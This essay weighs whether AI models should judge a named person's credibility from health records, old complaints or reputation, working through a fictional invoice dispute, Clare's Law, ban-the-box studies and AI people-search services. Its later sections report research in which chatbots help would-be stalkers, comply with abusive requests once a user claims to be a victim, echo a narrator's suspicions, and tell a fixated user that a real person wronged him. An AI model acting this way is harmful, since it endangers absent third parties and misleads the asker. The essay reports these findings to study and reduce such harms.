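# Should AI Systems Judge the Credibility of Named Individuals from Their Personal History?

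## What is asked when someone asks whether a person is credible

Credibility is how far a person's statement deserves belief. It depends on honesty, meaning whether the speaker says what she believes, and on whether her beliefs are accurate. Courts, employers, insurers and journalists judge credibility as part of their work. Everyone else does it informally, since much of what people know about events comes from other people's accounts.

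People now do some of this judging with large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which generate text in reply to a written request. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a writer describes using ChatGPT as a couple's counsellor. Other people ask a model why a supervisor has become unfriendly, or who was in the wrong in a quarrel. Asking whether a named person can be believed is similar, but the consequences may be more serious, because the asker (the person or organisation that puts the question) may act on the answer against someone who never sees the conversation.

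In a fictional case, a bookkeeper named Dana Reyes accuses a manager of falsifying invoices. A colleague describes the accusation to an AI assistant and asks whether Reyes can be believed. The colleague adds that Reyes was once hospitalized for bipolar disorder, that an earlier workplace complaint involving her was closed without a finding, and that people at the office find her "difficult". The colleague gives no information about the invoices themselves.

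### Four readings of the question

The colleague may be asking whether Reyes is honest, meaning whether she believes her own accusation. Or the colleague may doubt her perception and memory, since an honest bookkeeper can misread a ledger or confuse two suppliers. The colleague may also be asking whether she is trustworthy in general, someone to lend money to or leave in charge of an office. Or the colleague may only want to know whether this one statement is true, and be asking about Reyes's character because the invoices aren't available to check. These questions can easily have different answers, since Reyes could be honest but mistaken, or careless in most things but right about the manager.

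Lawyers have divided credibility into components in different ways. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, a drafting memorandum for the US Federal Rules of Evidence, treats it as the product of perception (did the witness observe the event, and accurately?), memory (have later events altered what she retained?) and narration (do her words convey it fully, in their ordinary sense?). Some writers add sincerity as a fourth component. The committee declined to, because a lie undermines the other three. A witness who describes an event she never saw has no perception or memory of it, and her narrative does not relate the facts. These defects are much the same if she sincerely believes her story. The committee's published note, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), keeps that view.

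The committee's approach makes sense for a company that only wants to know whether its invoices are sound, because an invented accusation and an honest misreading are equally false. But the difference matters a great deal to Reyes, because only inventing an accusation is misconduct.

Canadian judges distinguish credibility from reliability. Preshaw and Parlow, summarising the case law for the law firm Kornfeld LLP, write that credibility relates to honesty and reliability to accuracy, and that a credible witness is not necessarily reliable. A court may also accept part of a witness's evidence and reject the rest. For instance, a judge could accept that Reyes saw two invoices with the same number and still doubt her conclusion about who produced them.

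Psychologists make a similar distinction. Moore, in *Adult witness credibility*, drew on earlier research suggesting that an adult witness's credibility has at least two components, perceived honesty and perceived cognitive accuracy, and varied both in an experiment with 383 participants. Ashcroft (2026), in *Credibility vs Reliability*, describes a paper by Brennen, Blandhol and Magnussen that also separates out factual truth, meaning what happened regardless of what any witness believes. According to Ashcroft, they complain that legal systems define credibility in "divergent and contradictory" ways.

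Simon-Kerr (2021), in *Credibility in an Age of Algorithms*, found another ambiguity, this one within American law. Courts there commonly explain that evidence about a witness's credibility shows her propensity for truthfulness, which is a prediction about how likely she is to lie. Yet they attend most to her demeanour and prior convictions, which in Simon-Kerr's view predict lying poorly and really mark her as worthy or unworthy of belief, a judgment closer to social standing than to a forecast. Simon-Kerr distinguishes both meanings from the plausibility of the story and from bias, such as a grudge that Reyes might hold against the manager. The main division appears in an old formula from the theologian Richard Hooker, which Simon-Kerr quotes by way of a court judgment and which says that things become credible through the "known condition and quality of the utterer" or through their own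 likelihood of truth.

A model's answer can follow either half of Hooker's formula. It can give a verdict, which is an overall judgment, in words or as a score, of whether the subject is trustworthy. Or it can give a claim assessment, which weighs the evidence for a specific statement without judging the speaker.

General trustworthiness is broader than credibility in any of these senses. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) uses a standard definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, and divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. These can vary independently, so if Reyes is skilled with ledgers, cold towards colleagues and scrupulous about money, "is she trustworthy?" has no single answer. Ability is also specific to a field. Skill in bookkeeping makes a person's report about invoices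 more likely to be accurate, but not their report about a road accident.

### The history that askers offer

The colleague's three additions are examples of the kinds of personal history that askers commonly bring. Mental health records include diagnoses, hospital stays and prescriptions. Clinicians write them to treat a patient, and an asker often knows of them only secondhand, as a label without dates or severity. The colleague mentions a hospital stay but does not say when it happened or whether Reyes was ill when she examined the invoices.

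A past allegation may be one that the subject made against someone else or one that someone made against her, and the two are easy to confuse. Askers offer accusations she made as a sign that she accuses people lightly, and accusations against her as a sign of bad character. The colleague does not say which kind the earlier complaint was. We can't tell from "closed without a finding" either, because it means only that nobody decided whether the complaint was true. An investigator may have run out of evidence, or the person who complained may have left the company.

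Reputation is what other people say about the subject. It may reflect years of observation by many colleagues, or one person's irritation repeated by others. "Difficult" could describe someone who quarrels over nothing or someone who refuses to sign off on bad paperwork. As Simon-Kerr recounts, early American credit ratings rested mainly on reputation and favoured people who behaved as though they were a good bet. In the early twentieth century, the agencies began to separate creditworthiness from this broader notion of credibility, and they gradually refined their scores to measure the likelihood of default. Defaults can be checked against repayment records, but there is seldom so clear a record of whether Reyes is telling the truth about a manager.

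Lawyers call a person's history character evidence when someone offers it to show how she probably acted or whether she is truthful. They call the step from "she did this before" to "she is doing it now" the propensity inference.

### How the history reaches the model

A diagnosis or an old complaint can enter an answer because the asker pasted it into the conversation, the model drew it from its training data, or the model found it on the web. How the information got there affects how much anyone should rely on it.

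Anyone who reads the conversation can see what pasted history the model was given, but the asker chose that history. The Advisory Committee on Evidence named three conditions that help to expose a witness's errors: an oath, presence before the court and the opposing side, and cross-examination. The colleague's message meets none of them. Reyes is not there to explain the hospital stay, and nobody questions the colleague about where the word "difficult" came from. A model can ask for more detail, but that detail also comes from the colleague. Faith Drew, a family therapist whom Michigan Public interviewed, raised a related worry about people who consult a chatbot alone and lose sight of the partner they are asking about.

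The result also depends on how the asker tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models assign blame in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of the judgments, little more than the models' normal variation between runs. Retelling the same dispute from a different point of view altered 24.3%. When the researchers added a line in which the narrator admitted to having reacted this way before, the models tended to blame the narrator more for the same dispute.

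In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models ambiguous social situations that no available evidence could settle. Only 9 of 72 answers left the matter open. The models built on the narrator's suspicion or hope in 36% of first-person accounts and 19% of third-person ones. The sample is small, one author coded the answers, and the models date from March 2025. Even so, the findings are relevant here because the colleague also gives a one-sided account and asks for it to be settled.

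Recall has a different weakness, since a model usually has little to recall about a private person. *PhantomBench* describes it as well established that models fabricate more about things that are rare in their training text, and *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) makes the same point about people. A model has only weak, statistical associations with someone its training text rarely mentions, and it may invent attributes when the context is sparse.

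*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist and finds that they behave very similarly on rare but real ones.

Telling a model to answer only if it knows the answer does not always help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model told to give a researcher's birthday only if it knew the date gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Models do better, though unevenly, on people with a public record. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports on questions about scientists who, unlike Reyes, have Wikipedia pages. Each question had a right and a wrong candidate. One GPT setting gave false answers in roughly 8 to 14% of cases and one DeepSeek setting in roughly 35 to 41%, depending on which candidate was more famous.

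Shared names are another hazard. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three current commercial models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. When a text contradicted what a model had learned about the famous person, all three models followed the text. When the text left out a fact, one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, drew on what it had learned about the famous person. It assigned that person's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name. Almost all of these additions were true of the celebrity, but the text supported none of them. Offering a bonus for definite answers made the problem worse, which matters if an asker insists on a yes or a no. A one-sentence reminder that the person might merely share a famous name removed it. Wang and Song tested facts such as occupation and age, not honesty, but a namesake's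 fraud conviction could enter an answer about Reyes in the same way.

Web search can supply recent material with a source the asker can open, but it can also miss a great deal. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that paywalls, technical faults and website settings may keep the model from accessing a page. A search may therefore find a report of an accusation but miss the report that cleared the subject. The help page also says that a model may express high confidence in a wrong answer.

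The larger difficulty is finding the right person. Banks face it in adverse media screening, the search for damaging news about customers. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes matching a name in an article to a specific individual as a longstanding challenge. *SearchAuditor* (2026) documents a model that had to identify someone from a description. The model took a clue from a crossword-answer site in its search results, used it to search again, and concluded that the results clearly pointed to one man. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that models in a simulated shop altered the wrong customer's account and leaked its data when a lookup returned that customer first. Showing the models every matching record reduced both errors. A model faces much the same problem when a search for "Dana Reyes" ranks a different Dana Reyes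 first.

Search also widens the inquiry beyond what the asker knew. The colleague offered three items about Reyes, and a model with a search tool could find many more. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studies the privacy risks that arise when models gather a person's scattered public traces.

### Three positions on how a model should respond

One view is that the model should answer the colleague's question as asked, weighing Reyes's history with everything else and giving a verdict, because the colleague has to decide what to believe anyway. Another is that it should refuse to judge Reyes, because a verdict based on personal history can harm someone who has no chance to reply. A third is that it should assess the claim about the invoices and consider personal history only within limits, much as courts restrict character evidence.

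Part of the disagreement is about facts. If earlier complaints and office reputation predict whether a person is telling the truth now, leaving them out makes the answer worse. If they predict little, a verdict based on them is mostly guesswork. The hospital stay raises similar questions about whether a diagnosis of bipolar disorder changes the chance that Reyes is lying or mistaken, and whether that depends on her being ill at the time. Another question is how accurately models judge people, and whether they are equally accurate across groups. History that a careful investigator could use well might still mislead a model.

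Privacy, credit-reporting, AI and defamation laws may restrict what a model can do with a health record or say about a named person. These laws may apply differently to a colleague's private question than to an employer's routine screening of staff.

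## The case for answering the question

People who ask whether someone can be believed usually have a decision to make, such as choosing a babysitter by Friday or deciding whether to lend a cousin money. They often have to decide before they have proof, and if a model declines to give an opinion, they have to decide alone. A friend who had heard the same facts would say what she thought. On this view, a model should do the same, especially since it can draw on more general knowledge than most friends.

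One argument for answering is safety. In *Ask Amanda* (2022), an advice column for survivors of domestic violence, a woman wants to run a background check on a man she met on a dating app, but her friends think she is overreacting. The columnist replies that the friends should worry more about her safety than about "a stranger's level of comfort". Misplaced trust can also be expensive. The US Federal Trade Commission logged 55,604 reports of romance scams in the first nine months of 2025, with losses above $1.16 billion, according to Everything PR News' *AI Dating Safety Business Launched By PeopleFinders* (2026).

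The other part of the case is autonomy. An adult is free to form an opinion of a colleague or a date and to ask other people for theirs, so it seems odd to forbid her only a machine's opinion. A refusal can also hurt the person being judged. If the colleague in the invoice case asks about Dana Reyes's hospital stay and the model declines to discuss her, he keeps whatever suspicion he began with. He might learn from an answer that the stay is a poor reason to doubt her.

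### Clare's Law

Police in England and Wales already tell people about a partner's past under the Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme. It is better known as Clare's Law, after Clare Wood, whose former partner murdered her in 2009. All 43 police forces there have run it since March 2014. The scheme set a procedure for using the police's existing power to disclose information where necessary to prevent crime. The Home Office's *Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme* (2023) lays out that procedure in detail.

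Under the "right to ask", a person can apply for information about a current or former partner, as can a friend, relative or professional who is worried about them. Under the "right to know", police can disclose a danger they come across even if nobody has applied. When someone applies, staff search police databases within 24 hours, partly to see whether anyone is in immediate danger. If the application goes ahead, an officer or trained staff member meets the applicant within ten days, checks their identity and tries to establish that the request is genuine and not malicious. Applicants are also warned that they may be prosecuted if they lie to obtain a disclosure.

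The police then class the case as a "concern" or "no concern". They may count convictions, cases that never went to court, intelligence about violence, and behaviour towards earlier partners. They may disclose information only if disclosure is necessary to protect someone from crime, there is reasonable cause to suspect that the person would otherwise come to harm, and the intrusion on the partner's privacy is proportionate to the risk. They must also consider asking the partner for his or her side, but must not ask if doing so would endanger anyone. Other agencies, such as probation or a domestic abuse service, may advise, but the police make the final decision.

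The police disclose information to whoever is best placed to protect the person at risk, who may not be the applicant. If they tell someone else, they tell the applicant only that there is no information to disclose. The recipient gets a safety plan and enough information to make an informed choice about the relationship, which need not include the precise details of an offence. Police normally make the disclosure in person, ask the recipient to agree to keep it confidential, and leave nothing about it in writing. The process should take no more than 28 days. If the police disclose nothing, they must explain that there may still be a risk.

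Clare's Law is a good precedent for sometimes letting a private person learn about a named individual's past, including allegations that no court has tested. It is a weaker precedent for a chatbot, which can't check who is asking. A violent man looking for information to use against his former wife can claim that he is the one who is frightened. A chatbot also can't see police intelligence or hear from the subject. And the police are assessing a risk of violence, which is different from judging whether someone is telling the truth about invoices. The chatbot's main advantage is speed, which matters to someone who is meeting a date that night.

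### What deciders do when they cannot see a record

A second argument for answering is that hiding a person's history may not lead others to judge them more fairly. Someone who can't see a person's record may guess at it from the person's group, which economists call statistical discrimination. This most harms people without criminal records in groups where such records are common, because they can't show that the generalization doesn't fit them. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016) cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans. An employer who screened by race based on those figures would turn away the 75% of Black applicants who have no felony conviction.

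American "ban the box" laws made it possible to test this. They remove the question about convictions, often a box to tick, from job applications and delay any criminal records check until later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its law. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction. The law changed nothing for the many employers that had never asked about convictions, so Agan and Starr used them as a comparison group to separate the law's effect from other changes over the same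 months.

J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, reports that employers who asked about criminal records on applications called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without. Before ban-the-box laws took effect, companies that asked the question called back 10.7% of Black applicants and about 11.5% of white applicants, a difference small enough to be chance. After they removed the question, the rates were 10.4% and 14.8%, and white applicants' relative advantage had grown from 7% to 43%. White applicants with records gained the most, while Black applicants without records lost callbacks.

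Agan and Starr think employers were relying on exaggerated impressions of how much conviction rates differ by race. Their results for fictitious applicants with a GED, a substitute for a high school diploma, fit this explanation. Employers ignored the GED, although in the real world it predicts a criminal record much better than race does. They seem to have been following a stereotype rather than making their best guess.

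Later research is divided on whether the laws reduced Black men's employment, as opposed to their callbacks. Doleac and Hansen compared places that adopted the laws at different times and found that employment among young Black men without college degrees fell by 5.1%, as EconoFact's *The Effects of ‘Ban the Box’ on the Employment of Black Men* reports. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in how that study had coded the laws. It still found the effect in one national survey, but not in another whose much larger sample gave it a better chance of detecting the effect. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, examined more years and several types of law and found no systematic link with the employment of low-educated men in any racial or ethnic group. Craigie, whose work appears in CCRC's *New national study finds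 ban-the-box policies generally effective*, found that the laws helped people with records get public jobs, with no sign of racial stereotyping there, but called the evidence mixed once private employers are included.

These findings can all be true, because a callback is only the first step towards a job, and gains for men with records may offset losses for men without them. Starr said in Mother Jones' *“Ban the Box” Helps Ex-Cons Find Work* (2016) that the experiment does not necessarily condemn the laws. It is still good evidence that some employers used a racial stereotype to fill a gap in their information.

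The ban-the-box research applies only partly to credibility. In the experiment, the missing fact would have cleared most of the people whom employers passed over. A model that refused to look up whether a babysitter has a criminal record could do similar damage, since a nervous parent might then go by the babysitter's accent or neighbourhood. But the colleague already knows about Reyes's hospital stay, so refusing to answer hides nothing from him. The diagnosis may also bring in a stereotype, because many people hold exaggerated beliefs about people with bipolar disorder. The research therefore supports giving people accurate facts about an individual much more than it supports judging that individual by a label.

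### AI people checks

Several companies now sell something close to the answer this position calls for. PeopleFinders, an American people-search company, launched Stud or Dud in August 2026. A user enters a phone number, a full name, or a first name and a city. The service searches public records and other sources, which can include criminal, court, property and business records, according to DatingNews. It returns an AI-written summary along with "red flags" and "green flags", each rated high, medium or low confidence. It also compares the records with the claims on the person's dating profile. One report costs $5, and the service does not notify the person being searched.

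The company's sample report, as Everything PR News describes it, lists a fictional man's property, his job, a 2022 divorce, a 2017 drink-driving charge that a court dismissed, and an overall rating of "Low Risk". The man is called Jason McMahon. Yet the company says the product is not a "safety determination" and that nobody may use it to decide on jobs, housing or credit, uses that American credit-reporting law regulates. Its chief executive, Amber Higgins, says it leaves "the ultimate judgment to the user", which is hard to reconcile with a label like "Low Risk". Hayes (2026) observes in *A.I. Can Now Run Background Checks on First Dates* that Higgins asks users not to pass judgement even if the site does.

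A competitor, Sus AI, offers reports in under 30 seconds. In a favourable article, *Sus AI Is Turning the People-Search Market Into a Real-Time People Check Economy*, Pygas (2026) says the service draws on more than 600 million court records, registries in all 50 states and over 120 social networks, and looks for red flags and inconsistencies in social media profiles. The company claims 97% accuracy, but Pygas does not explain what that measures. Suppose, generously, that the service catches 97% of dangerous people and wrongly flags only 3% of harmless ones. If 20 in every 1,000 people are dangerous, it would correctly flag about 19 and wrongly flag about 29, so most of the people it flagged would be harmless.

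DateGuard.ai's method is further removed from a person's record. In *New Pre-Date Screening Tool Uses Research-Backed Vocal Biomarkers to Vet Matches* (2026), the company advertises an analysis of people's voices to assess "emotional compatibility" before they meet.

Services of this kind have a poor history. In 2009, PeopleFinders sold an iPhone app under the same name, Stud or Dud. Technologizer's *Stud or Dud?* (2009) describes a report from the app that seemed to give the reviewer an alias he had never used. The FTC alleged that another people-search company, MyLife, told customers that people "may have" criminal or sex-offence records when they had none, and that many customers bought subscriptions to see them. *A Close Up Look at the Consumer Data Broker Radaris* (Krebs, 2024) reports that the Better Business Bureau gave Radaris an "F" for ignoring removal requests. Radaris reports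 list current and past addresses and relatives' phone numbers, which would be as useful to a stalker as to a cautious dater, and a $5 search has no officer to tell the two apart, as Clare's Law does.

In 2022 Tinder began offering a narrower service, checks for violent criminal history at $2.50 each (Mellor, 2022, *Tinder will let you perform background checks before swiping right for $2.50*). The nonprofit Garbo ran the checks, and its founder, Kosmides (2023), described the service as an attempt to balance privacy with protection.

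### Public figures and journalists' sources

The case for answering is strongest for public figures. A minister who asks voters to trust a promise about taxes makes her own reliability an issue. Her earlier promises are on record, other people have checked them, and she can respond publicly to a model's mistakes. If she has repeatedly given false figures about the budget, a voter who asks whether to believe the latest one should be told, since a refusal would seem to protect only the minister.

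Journalists who vet their sources have a similarly good claim. A source's motives and past fabrications are clearly relevant when an editor decides whether to print an allegation, because a false one can ruin a third person. Reporters also have methods for checking what they find, and Schick (2013), in *This Valentine’s Day, background your date using public records*, demonstrates some of them on himself. To test whether he attended Gonzaga University, he searches for PDF files and finds a graduation programme with his name and year, then notes that it fits an address already known to be his. ProPublica warns that judges usually issue emergency restraining orders without hearing from both sides, so an order may reflect only one side's account. A model could usefully give the same warning to anyone who finds such an order against a date. Both examples concern particular facts, though, which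 a reporter can use without an overall rating of the person.

### From facts to a verdict

A right to know something about the subject wouldn't by itself justify having a machine draw the conclusion. Under Clare's Law, the police judge the risk, but they tell the recipient what happened and leave her to decide about the relationship. The ban-the-box experiment concerned whether employers could see if applicants had a criminal record, and nobody rated the applicants for them.

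People can protect themselves without a verdict on someone's character. Suppose a parent thinks that harm from a bad babysitter would be a thousand times worse than the trouble of finding another. She should then look elsewhere once the chance of harm passes one in a thousand. At that level the babysitter is almost certainly harmless, so a model would be wrong to call him untrustworthy, but the parent would still be right to be careful. A model can help her check references or arrange a trial visit without judging his character. The colleague's case is even easier, because he can ask someone to look at the invoices.

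Defenders of answering rightly point out that bare facts can mislead people who don't know how much weight to give them. The employers in Agan and Starr's experiment, for example, evidently misjudged what they could infer from race. Someone who reads that a court dismissed a man's drink-driving charge in 2017 may need to be told that the charge is almost no evidence of whether he is lying about his job. So a model that only listed records would often be unhelpful, and it should at least explain how much weight each one deserves.

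The hardest cases are those with no other evidence to check. Two brothers give opposite accounts of a loan that neither wrote down, and their sister has to act on one of them. A friend would probably pick a side, and the sister may reasonably want a model to do the same. But a friend who has known both brothers for years has better grounds for an opinion than a model that has only the sister's account of them. The model's answer may also depend on how she tells the story, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment showed.

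## The case for refusing to judge the person

The case for refusing to judge whether someone is honest or trustworthy starts from what a verdict can do to people who are absent from the conversation. Neither brother would be present when his sister asked a model which of them to believe, and Dana Reyes takes no part in the colleague's conversation. A model that refuses to judge Reyes can still explain how to get invoices checked.

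The four main arguments for refusing concern prejudice, privacy, fair procedure and scale. They don't depend on one another, and some support a much broader refusal than others.

### Prejudice about the speaker

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice about who a speaker is leads someone to believe her less than she deserves. Honest mistakes don't count, so if the colleague doubts Reyes because he has confused her with another bookkeeper, he has not done her this injustice. For Fricker, the injustice wrongs someone as a knower, a person who can tell others things worth knowing. It can also do practical harm, since a company that disbelieves Reyes may go on paying false invoices.

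The argument for refusal is that labels such as "bipolar" and "difficult" often carry prejudice, and a model asked to judge someone by them will tend to pass that prejudice on. The colleague's message includes the labels but not the invoices, which encourages readers to doubt Reyes before they have considered what she saw. People at the office may even call her difficult because she questions paperwork, in which case her habit of raising concerns becomes a reason to dismiss this one.

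*How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (Pozzi, 2023) applies Fricker's idea to a machine-generated score. American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and software companies use them to score each patient's risk of misuse. The law review article *Dosing Discrimination* explains that the companies choose details of a patient's prescriptions as proxies for misuse and use proprietary algorithms to combine them. Pozzi describes Kathryn, a woman in acute pain who could not get medication because her score was high. She had never misused drugs, but the score left her little chance of convincing anyone.

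Pozzi gives three reasons against using AI to score patients' credibility from their personal history. Doctors may trust the machine over the patient without good grounds, a tendency known as automation bias. The score may rest on spurious correlations, particularly for patients from disadvantaged groups. And the errors spread so widely that doctors find them hard to spot and correct.

Bamboo Health, which makes a widely used opioid risk score, says that the score should only guide doctors. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Daniel Wolfe on the Dangers of Algorithmic Prescriptions*, Wolfe replies that many doctors use it as a pretext for reducing or stopping pain medication. Users could just as easily ignore a chatbot's reminder that its verdict on Reyes is only an opinion. The scores may not be very accurate either. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*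 reports that a similar score, made by the health software company Epic, predicted poorly in its first outside evaluation.

In *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi argues that machine learning can induce this kind of injustice, despite the objection that a score has no attitudes and so can't be prejudiced. It makes little difference to Kathryn whether the fault lies in the software or in her doctor's deference to it. A more serious objection is that believing a speaker less is unjust only if they deserved to be believed more. Some patients do misuse opioids and deny it. In a commentary on Pozzi, Burns describes a doctor who must weigh a high score against the patient's denial. Ignoring a score that did predict misuse could harm the patient.

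Defenders of refusal can accept this and still ask for evidence that a label predicts the thing in dispute. Kathryn's score was at least designed to predict drug misuse, whereas the word "difficult" wasn't designed to predict false accusations about invoices. The colleague also doesn't know enough about the hospital stay to say how it could have affected what Reyes saw. The argument therefore works well against verdicts based on labels like these, but it is much weaker against a verdict based on, say, two earlier accusations that Reyes admitted inventing.

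### Information shared with a doctor

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, understands privacy as contextual integrity, which means that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Reyes's clinicians learned about her illness in confidence so that they could treat her, and they may tell her family doctor for the same reason. When the information reaches a colleague who has questions about invoices, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

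On this view, whether information is secret matters less than everyday talk about privacy suggests. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on chatbots and violence against women, describes an American stalker who programmed chatbots to impersonate a former friend. The stalker supplied details such as her hobbies, her husband's workplace and the date of her mother's death. Many of her friends would have known these things, and she may have been happy for them to know. The harm came from the stalker giving the details to chatbots that impersonated her.

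The same reasoning applies after a leak. A model can still protect Reyes by declining to use the record of her hospital stay, even though the colleague already knows about it. A verdict on her credibility would put the record to a new use that could damage her standing at work, and the colleague could repeat the verdict to people who had never heard about her illness. Other patients also have an interest in the refusal, because someone who expects a hospital stay to count against her word for years has a reason to avoid treatment.

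However, contextual integrity does not rule out every unwelcome disclosure. Nissenbaum allows that a new flow of information may be better than the customary one if it serves important values. Clare's Law is a plausible example, since it discloses a record of violence to protect someone from further violence. The norms of medicine also do not cover a minister's false budget figures, which she gave to the public to judge. The argument therefore supports leaving medical history out of a judgment about invoices, but it does not show that a model should never judge anyone.

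### No notice, no reply and no appeal

If Reyes's employer opened a formal investigation, she would normally find out that someone doubted her account and get a chance to answer. She gets neither when her colleague discusses her with a model. She can't explain that she was well when she examined the invoices, or that the earlier complaint concerned something else. And if the model misjudges her, she has nobody to appeal to. The argument is that people should have a chance to contest judgments that could seriously harm them, and that a model in a private conversation can't give them one.

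Arguing with the chatbot herself would not help Reyes much. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked chatbots to write messages justifying digital abuse. When a chatbot complied, they explained in the same conversation why the message was harmful, and it acknowledged the criticism. They then repeated the requests in new conversations, and 96 to 100% of those that had worked before worked again. Correcting a commercial chatbot in a conversation does not update its underlying model, so even if Reyes won her argument, it would not carry over to her colleague's next conversation.

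We expect formal procedures from courts and employers because of the power they have. A chatbot can't dismiss Reyes, and friends discuss absent people all the time without such procedures, so requiring them seems excessive when the asker is merely curious. But the asker may be her employer, and the model often can't tell. Unlike a chatbot, a friend who has misjudged Reyes may also meet her next week and reconsider.

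A quick answer also risks replacing a better procedure. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that algorithms unsuited to a task do more harm when they push aside an established social process for doing it. The essay is about the spread of content on social media, but an employer who skipped an investigation because of a chatbot's verdict would be making a similar mistake. Leaving the final decision to a human may not be enough to prevent it. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) argues that people's control over medical AI depends partly on treating patients fairly as sources of knowledge, which requires attention to unequal power. Reyes's position is comparable to that of the patients, because her job depends on the people who would read the verdict.

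Much of this argument concerns the duties of the person asking. Most of the objection no longer applies if an employer has heard Reyes's side and wants help comparing two accounts. An AI system could ask whether the employer has heard her side before it says anything about her.

### One model and many askers

Suppose Reyes leaves the company and applies to ten employers, each of whom asks an adviser whether she is trustworthy. Each adviser has a 20% chance of wrongly saying no. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, two employers will reject her on average, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten employers ask the same model and get the same answer. The average is still two rejections, but the chance that all ten employers reject her is 20%.

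Another argument for refusing is that many people may consult the same model. People can usually withstand some unfair gossip because others haven't heard it or don't believe it, but a shared model can remove that protection. It can also make a mistake look well supported, since ten employers who compare their opinions of an applicant may not realize that all ten came from the same model. If the model is biased against a group, it would harm many of the group's members in this way.

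A defender of verdicts could answer that the model may be more accurate than the gossip it replaces. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, the average number of rejections across ten applications would fall to 0.5, but the chance of being rejected everywhere would be 5%, still far higher than with independent advisers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to be rejected for every job than for a few. It is arguably much worse, because someone with one job offer out of ten can still earn a living.

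The example also exaggerates the contrast between human advisers and models. Gossip spreads, so human advisers are seldom independent, and models don't always give the same answer, because different askers tell the story differently. Identical errors are most likely when many organizations give one model the same records and instructions, as in routine staff screening. The argument is strong there, but it gives little reason to refuse to answer the colleague, who may be the only person ever to ask about Reyes.

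### Askers who mean harm

So far the people asking have been curious, worried or careless, but some are dangerous. In October 2026 the technology site Digital Trends reported that chatbots could help stalkers spy on their victims (Mehrotra, 2026, *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers*).

The story names the same chatbots as *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that appears to be its source.

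Prakash and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two services built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, mainly to learn how well they advise people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. But 54 of the 193 questions the researchers gathered, many from online forums, seemed to come from people who wanted to do the monitoring. All four chatbots could assist these people, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of such questions. That fraction is rough because the researchers seem to have checked only six such questions by hand for those two services. The two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are also now old.

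For GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers began every question by saying that the asker was a victim of abuse, which an abuser could also claim. Emma Pickering of the domestic abuse charity Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues that some chatbots refuse a direct request for help with stalking but reveal similar information when the user claims to be in danger.

Newer models differ widely in what they refuse. In December 2025, Lyu and colleagues sent each of six chatbots 1,600 requests for messages justifying digital abuse. Four of the chatbots refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while the other two, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused most of them. In matched pairs of requests, however, those two were 4.4 and 10.8 times as likely to comply when the target was an intimate partner instead of a stranger or acquaintance. The researchers drew many of the pairs from kinds of request that had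 already succeeded, so these ratios don't describe ordinary use. When Futurism, a technology magazine, asked for stalking advice, Grok gave it, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined.

Most of this evidence concerns surveillance and threats rather than judgments of someone's honesty. The closest match comes from Futurism's journalists, who found at least ten cases, quoted by McGlynn and colleagues, in which chatbots reinforced a user's fixation on a real person. Some chatbots insisted to a would-be stalker that the target had gravely wronged the user, which gave a judgment of a named person to someone who might hurt her. The cases don't show how often this happens, but they suggest a reason for caution when a user wants to hear that a former partner is a liar, since he may be the man she has accused.

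### What refusal leaves the asker with

The main objection to refusal is that the asker will keep relying on rumour or turn to worse sources than the chatbot. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier findings that search engines and forums often give abuse survivors incomplete, inaccurate or unsafe guidance. But in their own study, experts assessed 268 chatbot answers to survivors' questions and found something inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in 86% of them.

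A model can decline to judge Reyes and still help the colleague assess the rumour. It can explain that a complaint closed without a finding doesn't show who was right, and that a hospital stay of unknown date is no basis for calling her a liar. It can then suggest that someone who doesn't report to the manager compare the invoices with delivery records. The colleague would be better informed than if the model had agreed that Reyes sounds unreliable.

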